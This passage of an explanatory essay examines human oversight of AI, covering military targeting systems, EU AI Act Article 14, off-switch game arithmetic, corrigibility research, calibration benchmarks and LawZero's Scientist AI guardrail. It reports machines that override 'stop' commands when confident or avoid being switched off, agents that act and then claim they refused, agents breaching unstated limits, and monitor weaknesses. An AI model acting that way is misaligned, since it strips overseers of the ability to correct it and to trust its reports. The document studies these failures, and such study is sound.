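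A high rate of harmless requests explains why attention fades. A user who checks 200 requests a day for 20 seconds each spends more than an hour on them, and on these numbers would see a damaging one about once a week. Many users decide that checking is not worth the time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

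Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. They seem to have shifted from approving actions towards watching for trouble. This may be a sensible use of limited attention when a mistake is easy to undo. It is much less reassuring when one command could delete a company's only copy of its records, because the user may notice only afterwards.

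### AI-assisted targeting

Armed forces use AI to speed up the choice of targets, and they usually keep a person in charge of the final decision. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a system called Maven to do this with about twenty people. According to Kahn and colleagues, it performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. In the war against Iran in 2026, the same system reportedly brought information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Far fewer people are now in a position to notice that something is wrong, though the scrutiny of each decision hasn't necessarily fallen a hundredfold, because many of the 2,000 were presumably collecting information rather than checking it.

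Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the best-known case, and many claims about it are disputed. The Israeli military has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel, which recommends targets to an analyst who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, who led the military until early 2023, said the system produced 100 targets a day in the fighting of May 2021. Before that, he said, analysts had found about 50 a year.

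Six Israeli intelligence officers made more serious claims about another system, Lavender. Speaking anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call, they alleged that it had listed as many as 37,000 men as suspected militants. They said the military approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding the system about 90% accurate. One described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human", apart from a stamp of approval.

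The military rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a 2024 Washington Post investigation, also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. No outsider has been able to inspect the records, so it remains uncertain how carefully analysts reviewed these targets and how many people died because of errors.

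If the allegations are right, a list of 37,000 names that was 90% accurate would contain about 3,700 wrong ones. Checking each name for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, or 37 days for fifty analysts working ten hours a day. A military that spent 20 seconds on each name would therefore have chosen speed over accuracy, since the list was short enough to check more carefully.

If Kahn and colleagues are right that commanders knowingly accepted a certain share of errors, analysts who approved targets at that standard were following policy rather than showing automation bias. This would still be troubling, because even a reviewer with time, evidence, skill and authority will not stop errors that the organisation has decided to tolerate.

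Refusals can also be used to improve the system. In a report on the 2021 fighting, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, said that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded the cases that analysts examined and rejected. Those records could have been used to train the system to recognize its mistakes.

### What improves review

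The easiest improvement is probably to let reviewers see the machine fail before they have to rely on it. In Tao's experiment a single failure was enough. However, people saw a false alarm and were then tested on another false alarm. The same lesson might make them ignore a real attack, or might not help them notice one that the machine misses. Airline pilots practise many different failures in simulators, and the dam's engineers would need similar variety. They would also need to repeat the practice, since nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

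Telling people about a machine's limits seems to do much less. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, cite an experiment with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The written warnings that Wisconsin's highest court requires had "no significant effect" on participants' decisions.

Whether people form their own judgment before or after they see the AI's output may also matter. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a presentation on nuclear safety review, warns that reviewing changes when people routinely see the AI's output first. The change is gradual and hard for the reviewers themselves to detect. The dam's owner could make the engineer record her own forecast before she sees the machine's. If the two disagreed, she would have a reason to phone the farmer. Kahn and colleagues' participants also committed to an answer before they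 got advice, which may help explain why so few of them followed bad advice.

Stein also points out that reviewers make errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Reading the output more carefully cannot prevent these errors, because there is no output to read. Someone also has to sometimes check the underlying data even when there is no warning.

Independent evidence matters more than any of these, as the example of the two missile detectors showed. Phoning the farmer would help the engineer more than getting a better chart from the machine.

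It can be hard for leaders to know whether their evidence is independent. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) warns that those making decisions about nuclear weapons may not realise that AI has shaped what they know. A satellite analyst may use one program to interpret an image, and an intelligence officer may use another to write a summary that doesn't mention AI. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising a nuclear launch. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, welcomes this but thinks it doesn't address the harder problem of AI's unnoticed influence on the information leaders receive. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, so that a president hearing three reports could at least ask whether they all relied on the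 same model.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference. Their 2026 analysis found that people gained more from an AI when it gave explanations, and that results were better when people and machines did separate parts of a task. Neither of the 2026 findings shows cause and effect, because the experiments differed in many other ways. Still, dividing the work suits the dam well. The machine could forecast the river, which it does better than the engineer, while she checks whether the gauges are accurate.

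### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has written parts of this into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use in hiring, police use in investigations and utilities use to keep water and electricity supplies safe. The dam's gate system would probably count if the dam supplied either. Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In a way that suits the risk, the people overseeing it must be able to:

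- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

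The law therefore directly addresses skill and authority. It is weaker on time and evidence, since it sets no minimum review time and does not require reviewers to have a source of information besides the machine. A regulator could argue that oversight without enough time and independent information is not "effective". Judging by the COMPAS warnings, the duty to keep people aware of automation bias looks like the least useful part of the law.

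These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 will not cover missile warning or targeting, where a failure of review could kill the most people.

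### Whether to keep the reviewer

The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi criticise the widespread belief that people and machines will naturally decide better together. They argue that people struggle to oversee algorithms, often overlook their errors, and tend to make the result less accurate when they depart from the advice. Outside pressure makes this worse. A judge can follow a risk score without justifying the decision, but may have to give a long justification for departing from it and will look suspicious if the defendant reoffends. An organisation could reduce that pressure by asking for a written reason for approvals as well as refusals, at least when the stakes are high.

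Solove and Matsumi's essay concerns decisions about people, such as sentencing and hiring, where there may be no correct answer. They say machines may be better suited to things like the weather, which are easier to reduce to numbers. So their criticism applies more strongly to a choice between flooding 300 houses and risking a town than to a forecast of the river. They think machines are unfit to make moral judgments, and they would rather slow down the use of algorithms than let them run without people.

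The case for keeping review is strongest when a reviewer can only say no and saying no is safe. Suppose a machine recommends a nuclear strike and an officer can veto it but cannot order one. If the country's forces could survive an attack, a mistaken veto only delays the strike, while a correct veto prevents a war. The officer can be less accurate than the machine and it hardly matters, because even someone who vetoed half of all recommendations at random would halve the number of mistaken wars. A second person with a veto would help further, though less if both read the same screen than if their errors were independent.

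The engineer at the dam has no such safe choice. The town may flood if she wrongly keeps the gate shut, and 300 houses will flood if she wrongly opens it. Her review improves the decisions only if she is right more often than the machine when they disagree, and the power to veto does not ensure that. She is most likely to do better than the machine when she has information that it lacks, such as that branches have piled up against the gauge.

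## Whether an uncertain system will stop and ask

In the third version of the reply, a system that may have misread its data stops and asks. The appeal is that a person would have fewer requests to review. Someone who has to approve 200 a day soon stops looking at them closely, but if the system asked only about the five it was unsure of, she would have time to check each one properly. For this to work, the system needs a reason to ask rather than act, and it has to be unsure about the decisions it gets wrong.

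### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a machine and a person who both want what is best for the person. The machine has an action in mind but isn't certain that it would be good for her. It moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person
- shut itself down
- announce the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the machine off

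Suppose the dam's gate is open after a storm and the system is considering closing it to refill the reservoir. Closing the gate is worth +10 in saved water if the storm is over, but −50 if a second storm is coming. The system's readings give a 90% chance that the storm is over.

Closing the gate at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Shutting down leaves the gate open and is worth 0. An engineer who was always right would allow the closing only when it was good, so asking her is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

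Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the person always chooses correctly, the machine never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better whenever it gives some chance to both the action being good and the action being bad. It waits without being programmed to obey, because it treats her choice as data about whether the action is good. If it instead assumed that the off switch would be pressed at random half the time, whatever it was doing, waiting would be worth only 2 and it would do better to act.

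The game was designed for uncertainty about what people want, while the reply concerns uncertainty about what data mean. The arithmetic is the same as long as the person has information the machine lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with perfect information about the person's wishes could still lack a crucial fact that she knows.

Real engineers make mistakes. If this one gives the wrong answer with probability q, whether the closing is good or bad, asking her is worth

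**0.9 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.1 × q × 50 = 9 − 14q**

This is more than 4 when q is below 5/14, or about 0.36, so an engineer who is wrong a third of the time is still worth asking. But asking does harm when the person asked is not competent enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

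### How confidence removes the reason to ask

If the system is 99.9% sure that the storm is over, acting is worth 9.94 and asking is worth 9.99 − 10.04q, where q is the engineer's error rate. Asking is therefore better only if the engineer errs less than about once in 200 decisions, and few people are that reliable at night with a storm outside.

In general, let p be the system's probability that the action is good, G the gain if it is and L the loss if it isn't. As long as acting has a positive expected value, asking wins when

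**q < (1 − p)L ÷ (pG + (1 − p)L)**

| System's confidence | Loss if wrong | Value of acting | Value of asking a perfect engineer | Asking wins if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 4 | 9 | 36% |
| 99.9% | 50 | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 5,000 | 4.99 | 9.99 | 33% |

The last row best supports the reply. When a mistake would cause a very large loss, even a little uncertainty is a good reason to ask. But the system has to estimate the size of the possible loss correctly, and it has to be actually uncertain.

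Overconfidence removes a system's reason to ask, just as justified confidence does. Suppose the system reports 99.9% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, and the engineer is wrong 5% of the time. The system calculates that acting is worth 9.94 and asking is worth 9.49, so it acts. At its true accuracy, acting is worth 4 and asking is worth 8.3.

Telling the system to stop may not help either, because a system that treats a person's instruction only as evidence will override it if it is confident enough. If the system is 90% sure that closing the gate is right, a "stop" from this engineer lowers that probability to 32%, and the system leaves the gate open. If it is 99.9% sure, the same "stop" lowers the probability only to 98%. Closing the gate still looks worth 8.9, so the system closes it.

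Designers can't solve this by making a system doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more doubt than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Costs, repetition and private information

The simple game assumes that asking has no downside and that the machine makes only one decision. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes both assumptions. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless. In the example with 99.9% confidence, even a perfect engineer improves the result by only 0.05, so if waking her worsens it by more than that, the system has no reason to wake her.

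Repeated rounds create a different problem. Suppose the machine has 100 rounds to play, proposes a bad action in the first and is told "shut down". The answer shows that this action is bad, but another might be good, so the machine has a reason to stay on and propose that one. Freedman and Gleave could fix this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", so that "shut down" would mean no available action was worth taking. They concluded that such details strongly affect how readily the machine accepts correction.

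A machine can also have a reason to bypass a person who never makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with some code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer is old or new, and the assistant knows whether the code was written for old computers or new ones. All four combinations are equally likely:

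| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old computer | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| New computer | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse if her computer is old and agree if it is new, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, so under the best policy it acts without asking her half the time.

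If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in their model, such full communication always makes it safe to leave the decision to the person, but limited communication can make the machine defer less. At the dam, if the engineer can also see the fifty gauges that the system reads, the system has a better reason to ask.

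### Wrong starting assumptions

In the examples so far, the machine's uncertainty has covered the thing that might be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where it doesn't. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus in the machine's formula for what the person wants. Half the time this mistake is harmless, but otherwise the machine chooses an action that leaves the person 50 units worse off, while calculating that the action helps her greatly. It continues when she tells it to stop, because its formula rates the action highly whatever she wants.

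This disaster happens 5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the person would be better off without the machine.

If a machine gives zero probability to an error in its own formula, that probability stays at zero under Bayes' theorem, however often people tell it to stop. Carey's machine would therefore ignore a thousand such engineers telling it to stop, while even the dam system that was 99.9% sure would leave the gate open if two of them independently said "stop".

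Forcing the machine to obey a shutdown command raises the average to +0.9 in Carey's example. But the faulty machine will, if it can, avoid reaching the point where the person can stop it. Carey therefore wanted a small, separate shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work even if the rest of the system was badly wrong.

He also criticised a proposed safeguard in which a machine follows instructions for a trial period and then acts alone only if it has predicted those instructions accurately. Suppose the dam's system records "close halfway" and "close fully" as the same action. It will correctly predict "close" every time the engineer says "close halfway", pass the trial and then close the gate fully. The trial misses this error because it uses the same faulty categories as the system's decisions.

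One reply to Carey, which Gleave made in a comment on his essay with Freedman, is that every method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly. This is true, but people want an off switch mainly for such cases. Another commenter suggested giving the machine a much wider range of possible models, so that it always leaves some room for being mistaken. That would help with many errors, but Carey answers that reasoning about every possible world and set of values is intractable, so designers will have to use shortcuts, which may have bugs.

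Gleave also doubted that strict obedience was desirable. He preferred a machine that asks only when it is uncertain, "so long as the robot has calibrated uncertainty", meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

Deference may not have to come from uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes to Christiano, an AI safety researcher, the argument that training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make deference stable. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a generalisation of the off-switch game, the machine also learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. This is closer to how companies train language models, which do not normally use a formula to calculate the value of asking. Experiments are needed to show whether such training has succeeded.

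### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

On short questions, the best language models judge their own answers about as well as one person did. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. Some questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, could be answered only by someone who had been there.

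They measured the results with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guessed among the four options and always said 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, and the human volunteer scored 0.105. The volunteer got only 70.5% of the answers right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so the volunteer must have been better at telling good answers from bad ones to score almost the same. But the human score comes from one volunteer with a minute per question, which is weak evidence about people in general.

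Models do much worse at predicting whether an agent has completed a long task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Other agents running the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it worked:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
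| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models estimated similar chances of success for solutions that worked and solutions that failed. Given one of each, they rated the working solution higher only 51% to 58% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. If a system were only overconfident, estimating 73% when it should estimate 35%, its owner could correct for this by setting a higher threshold for asking a person. But because these models' estimates barely distinguish successes from failures, any threshold that sent most of the failures to a person would also send most of the successes.

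When told to look for bugs, the reviewing agents gave 45% of failed solutions a 70% or higher chance of success, down from 72% without the instruction. For the GPT model, the instruction lowered every estimate by about the same amount. The other two models seemed to become somewhat better at telling failures from successes, but with only 100 tasks this could be chance.

Asking several models also gives limited reassurance. When Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict success or failure before any work began, the three models agreed 87% of the time, but only 13% of those agreements were correct.

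A model's internal calculations may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy that is almost unrelated to stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this signal made it more accurate. A developer who can inspect the model might therefore be able to give a dam's owner a more accurate confidence figure than the "94%" on the screen.

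### Whether agents ask

Even an accurate confidence estimate is useless if it doesn't affect what the system does. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can therefore score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors.

How often agents ask for help varies widely between models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on 100 office tasks that lacked important information, and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through the work, which may be too late if the agent has already acted.

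Asking more often is not necessarily better. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other is the same task with one change that makes going ahead wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. Choosing at random would score at most 25%.

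The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% when they should not. They did worst when evidence conflicted, passing only 28% of those pairs. In one such task, a file's label gave its version as 2024, but an official registry listed it as 2025. The two conflicting river gauges pose the same kind of problem, and the third version of the reply depends most on machines being able to handle it.

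The table of losses suggested that a system should ask more readily when a mistake would be serious, but the models showed little sign of doing so. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that were only requests for information. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have questioned, and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

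When the warning sign appeared during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen it. In 2.6% of all tasks where agents should have held back, they took the action and then claimed to have refused. This is worse than never asking, because the user is told that nothing has happened.

Developers can probably improve on these results. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back better than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points. But OpenAI's GPT-5 series and DeepSeek's models became better at acting and worse at holding back, so general progress doesn't guarantee that models will get better at holding back.

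Telling a model to ask when it is unsure doesn't seem to be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, 2026) found that prompted models either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training models with two rewards, one for asking when a request is ambiguous and one for questions whose answers make the correct response more likely.

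### Errors that the system does not notice

If a system asks engineers only when it is unsure, they can catch only the errors it is unsure about. In the earlier model, the system makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year across 500 dams. Suppose it is unsure about 60% of these, and engineers catch 90% of the errors it refers to them. They stop 540, and the other 460 take effect. Even if the engineers caught every error referred to them, 400 would still take effect because the system would not refer those.

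This could still be better than asking engineers to review every request. If reviewing a million requests a year tired them so much that they caught only half of all errors, 500 errors would take effect instead of 460. The catastrophic risk depends on whether the dangerous errors are among those the system doubts.

Past cases suggest that systems often misread data without showing any sign of uncertainty. Boeing's MCAS software, the Soviet satellite system of 1983 and the American warning computers of 1979 all did this. The Uber car is the exception, since its changing labels could have triggered a request for the driver to take over.

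Missing rules cause the same problem as misleading data. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks in which the goal, the background information or the limits on the agent's actions were unclear or missing. When the goal was unclear, agents finished far fewer tasks, partly because some stopped to ask. When the limits were unclear, the share of tasks agents finished fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that stayed within the limits fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimated that fully answering the questions agents did ask would have helped them finish some of the incomplete tasks but prevented few of these violations.

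An agent that can finish its task has no obvious reason to ask whether it has missed a rule. If it breaks a rule that nobody told it about, the harm does not depend on who was to blame. Blaming the agent is a little unfair, since a new employee might do the same, though she might also guess that a file of passwords is off limits.

When a system asks good questions, its silence can also become more misleading. An engineer who gets a sensible question from it every few nights may take a night without one as a sign that the readings are fine.

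The remedy is to make the system stop and ask in response to triggers that do not depend on its own doubt. One such trigger is disagreement between two sensors, which now keeps Boeing's MCAS off. A warning from a separate predictor could be another. The dam's owner could also require the engineer's approval before the gate closes fully. That rule would apply even on nights when the system was confidently wrong, but the engineer would have to find the error without any warning about where to look.

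## Systems that interpret data but do not act

A warning from a separate predictor can stop a confident system only if the predictor is trustworthy. Under the fourth version of the reply, engineers would build predictors instead of agents wherever a mistake could be catastrophic. Machines would do the analysis, the second of the four stages from signal to action, and people would choose and act. Narrow systems have worked this way for decades. A weather model, for example, estimates the chance of rain and has no preference about whether it rains. It is much less clear whether engineers can build a predictor that knows as much about the world as the most capable agents and still has no preferences about what happens.

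In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool rather than an agent. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to a driver, who can ignore it. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that people tend to turn tools into agents. A company whose software acts on its own conclusions can outpace one that waits for somebody to read them, and a system that chooses what to look up or try next may also learn faster.

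The most detailed recent attempt to build a very capable tool comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, is now developing it.

### Three pillars of agency

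In LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- affordances, the actions open to a system
- goal-directedness, a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal
- intelligence, the ability to learn, remember and reason

A weighing scale has almost no affordances because it can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Fornasiere and colleagues think that removing any one of the three pillars greatly reduces the danger, and they want to keep the intelligence and limit the other two.

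LawZero defines a preference strictly. A program trained in the usual way to sort pictures has no preference, but it has one if its designers count mistakes about cats double. By this standard, a flood predictor trained to treat a missed flood as ten times worse than a false alarm also has a preference. LawZero would train the predictor only to estimate the chance of a flood, and would use separate code that people can read and change to weigh houses against the town.

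A useful system always has some affordances, or ways to affect the world, because somebody has to read its output and may act on it. A predictor with the goal of opening the gate could falsely report a flood to get someone to open it. The proposal therefore depends mostly on the system having no goals.

### Turning claims into evidence about who made them

Language models learn from text that people wrote to persuade, sell, entertain or deceive. Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a model trained on this text learns how people pursue goals through language, and also learns to repeat confident claims whether or not they are true. They propose rewriting the training text so that each claim names its source. For example, the false statement "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth."

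*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the whole process with an example. The Flat Earth Society's FAQ includes the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. An ordinary language model trained on many copies of this sentence becomes more likely to repeat it.

For the Scientist AI, software would first add "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" before a claim from that FAQ, which makes the new record true even if the claim is false. Only measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would enter the data as plain facts.

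During training, the system would look for explanations of why the society wrote this. It must always consider the possibility that the claim is true. Another explanation might be that the society's members reject gravity and need some other reason why dropped objects hit the ground. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system initially gives the claim a 50% probability, and that the society would publish the sentence with a probability of 99% if it were true and 90% if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the sentence raises the probability of the claim only to about 52%. A thousand copies on other websites add little evidence, because the same group's beliefs explain them all.

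Measurements are much stronger evidence. Gravity is about 0.5% stronger at the poles than at the equator, which is hard to explain if a flat Earth is accelerating upward in one piece. If this measurement is 10,000 times as likely when the claim is false, the probability that the claim is true falls to about 1 in 9,000.

A user could afterwards ask the system whether the Earth is accelerating upward, and it would give a probability near zero. If the user instead asked whether the society would publish that sentence, the probability would be near 100%. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that ordinary language models can answer only the second kind of question.

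The method has less evidence to use when nobody has measured anything. If a contractor reports that he recalibrated the gauge at the bridge in March, the system has to judge his reliability from other records. Bengio and colleagues assume that what a system learns about truth from science and mathematics will carry over to such cases, but they say developers must test this.

Measurements also need careful labels. A system should record "the bridge gauge showed 4.2 metres" rather than "the river stands at 4.2 metres", because branches could cause a false reading. Boeing's MCAS software in effect treated its vane's reading as the aircraft's actual angle of attack.

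### Training without feedback on consequences

Relabelling text would not stop a system from acquiring goals through rewards. If developers reward answers that users like, for example, the system may learn to flatter. LawZero would therefore train the predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, and never reward it for what happens after somebody uses a prediction. Fornasiere and colleagues call this consequence invariance.

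The predictor could still forecast the consequences of an action. For example, an engineer could ask how likely the town is to flood if she keeps the gate shut. Training would penalise an answer that fitted the data badly, but it would not reward the predictor for keeping the town dry.

Under this rule, Bengio and colleagues also forbid developers from choosing between finished versions by how their predictions turned out in use, which is how most people would choose a forecaster. Breaking the rule would do little harm with flood forecasts, because a forecast does not change the rain. But with elections or share prices, a version can earn a good record by making forecasts that help cause the outcomes they predict. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would also bring back the pressure to please. The rule therefore has to cover a company's commercial decisions as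 well as its training code.

### A free generator and a neutral estimator

An estimator that only assigns probabilities cannot produce new explanations. LawZero would add a generator to produce hypotheses and arguments, which the estimator would then evaluate. If the gauges at the bridge and the mill give conflicting readings, the generator might suggest that branches have piled up at the bridge, that the mill gauge has frozen, or that a flood has passed the bridge but not yet reached the mill. The estimator might assign these probabilities of 70%, 5% and 20%.

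Fornasiere and colleagues allow the generator to be misleading or even self-serving as long as the estimator is neutral. They compare this arrangement to a branch of mathematics in which a weak but reliable checker verifies proofs from a powerful, untrusted source.

The comparison holds for bad arguments but is less reassuring about missing ones. If the generator never lists branches, the estimator may divide the remaining probability among the wrong explanations. Asking for several separate lists of hypotheses would help, unless the generator omits the same hypothesis every time.

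The generator writes its hypotheses in ordinary language, so inspectors could check them for signs of a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator might hold information it cannot express in words, which inspectors would miss.

### What the June 2026 paper proves

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* deals with the danger that training might accidentally produce a predictor with a harmful aim. Designers specify a harm, such as the predictor escaping human oversight by copying itself to an outside server. A filter then withholds any answers that seem likely to contribute to this harm. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the filter, would raise the odds of the harm by more than a limit the designers set.

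The main theorem is

**chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R**

Suppose we sort all the predictors that random starting settings could produce, before any training, into groups that fit the data about equally well. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If R is one in 1,000, the same C gives a limit of 100%.

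The proof is short if we assume that C exists. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and that harming 100 users would require it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each. If 1% of predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

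But errors may share a cause, as they did when one faulty update affected 500 dams. If a predictor wrongly estimates that cutting people off from their friends does no harm, it might pass all 10,000 replies for that reason. The share of dangerous predictors could then be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a mistake would conflict with a lot of other data, so training would penalise it. This is plausible for friendship, which people have written about a great deal, but less so for hazards with few records. In an appendix, they concede that dangerous predictors may not be rare if training barely penalises the harmful errors.

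The argument that C is small depends on the ban on feedback. If training never rewards predictors for the consequences of their predictions, it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has chosen the data or the system's starting assumptions to cause harm.

According to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents that people build on top of the predictor.

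The exclusion of honest mistakes matters most when systems interpret data. The theorem defines danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the same data, and that expectation may be wrong. If nobody had recorded how sunlight reflects off high clouds, an ideal predictor might have reported an American attack in 1983 without counting as dangerous under the theorem. So even if every assumption holds, the theorem protects against wrong aims but not against the kind of misreading that Petrov faced.

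The paper's abstract also states that its guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". Building such a system takes little code. A program could get the predictor's probability that the town will stay dry for each position of the dam's gate, then set the gate to the position with the highest probability. The complete system would have a goal and make autonomous decisions, even though the predictor still had no goal. A critical forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, adds that the predictor's answers might themselves lead to agents. Someone who asks how to cure cancer might receive a plan whose first step is to build an agent that can do it.

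Bengio wants to build agents this way. He told 80,000 Hours that, after using the predictor as a safety check, LawZero's next step is an agent with similar guarantees. For the fourth version of the reply to hold, therefore, the predictor must have no goals, and someone must also either stop people from connecting it to the gate or show that the connected system is safe.

### Checking an agent's actions

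LawZero's nearer-term plan is to use the predictor in a guardrail for existing AI agents. When an agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance that the action will cause harm, and a separate program blocks it if the estimate exceeds a limit. The predictor itself does not act, but the guardrail as a whole makes an autonomous decision whenever it blocks or allows an action without asking a person.

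AI companies already use monitors, but Bengio sees weaknesses in both common kinds. A small monitor may be too simple to catch a clever agent, while a large one trained the same way as the agent may be no more trustworthy. A capable predictor without goals would avoid both problems.

A limit on each action can still allow a lot of harm in total. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with at most a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and agents take a billion actions. The expected number of harms could be as high as

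**1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000**

The actual number would usually be much lower, because most actions, such as opening a file, carry almost no risk, but the rule does not guarantee this. If each harm were one death, the total could approach the scale of a catastrophe.

| Limit on the chance of harm per action | Most expected harms in a million actions | Most expected harms in a billion actions |
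|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

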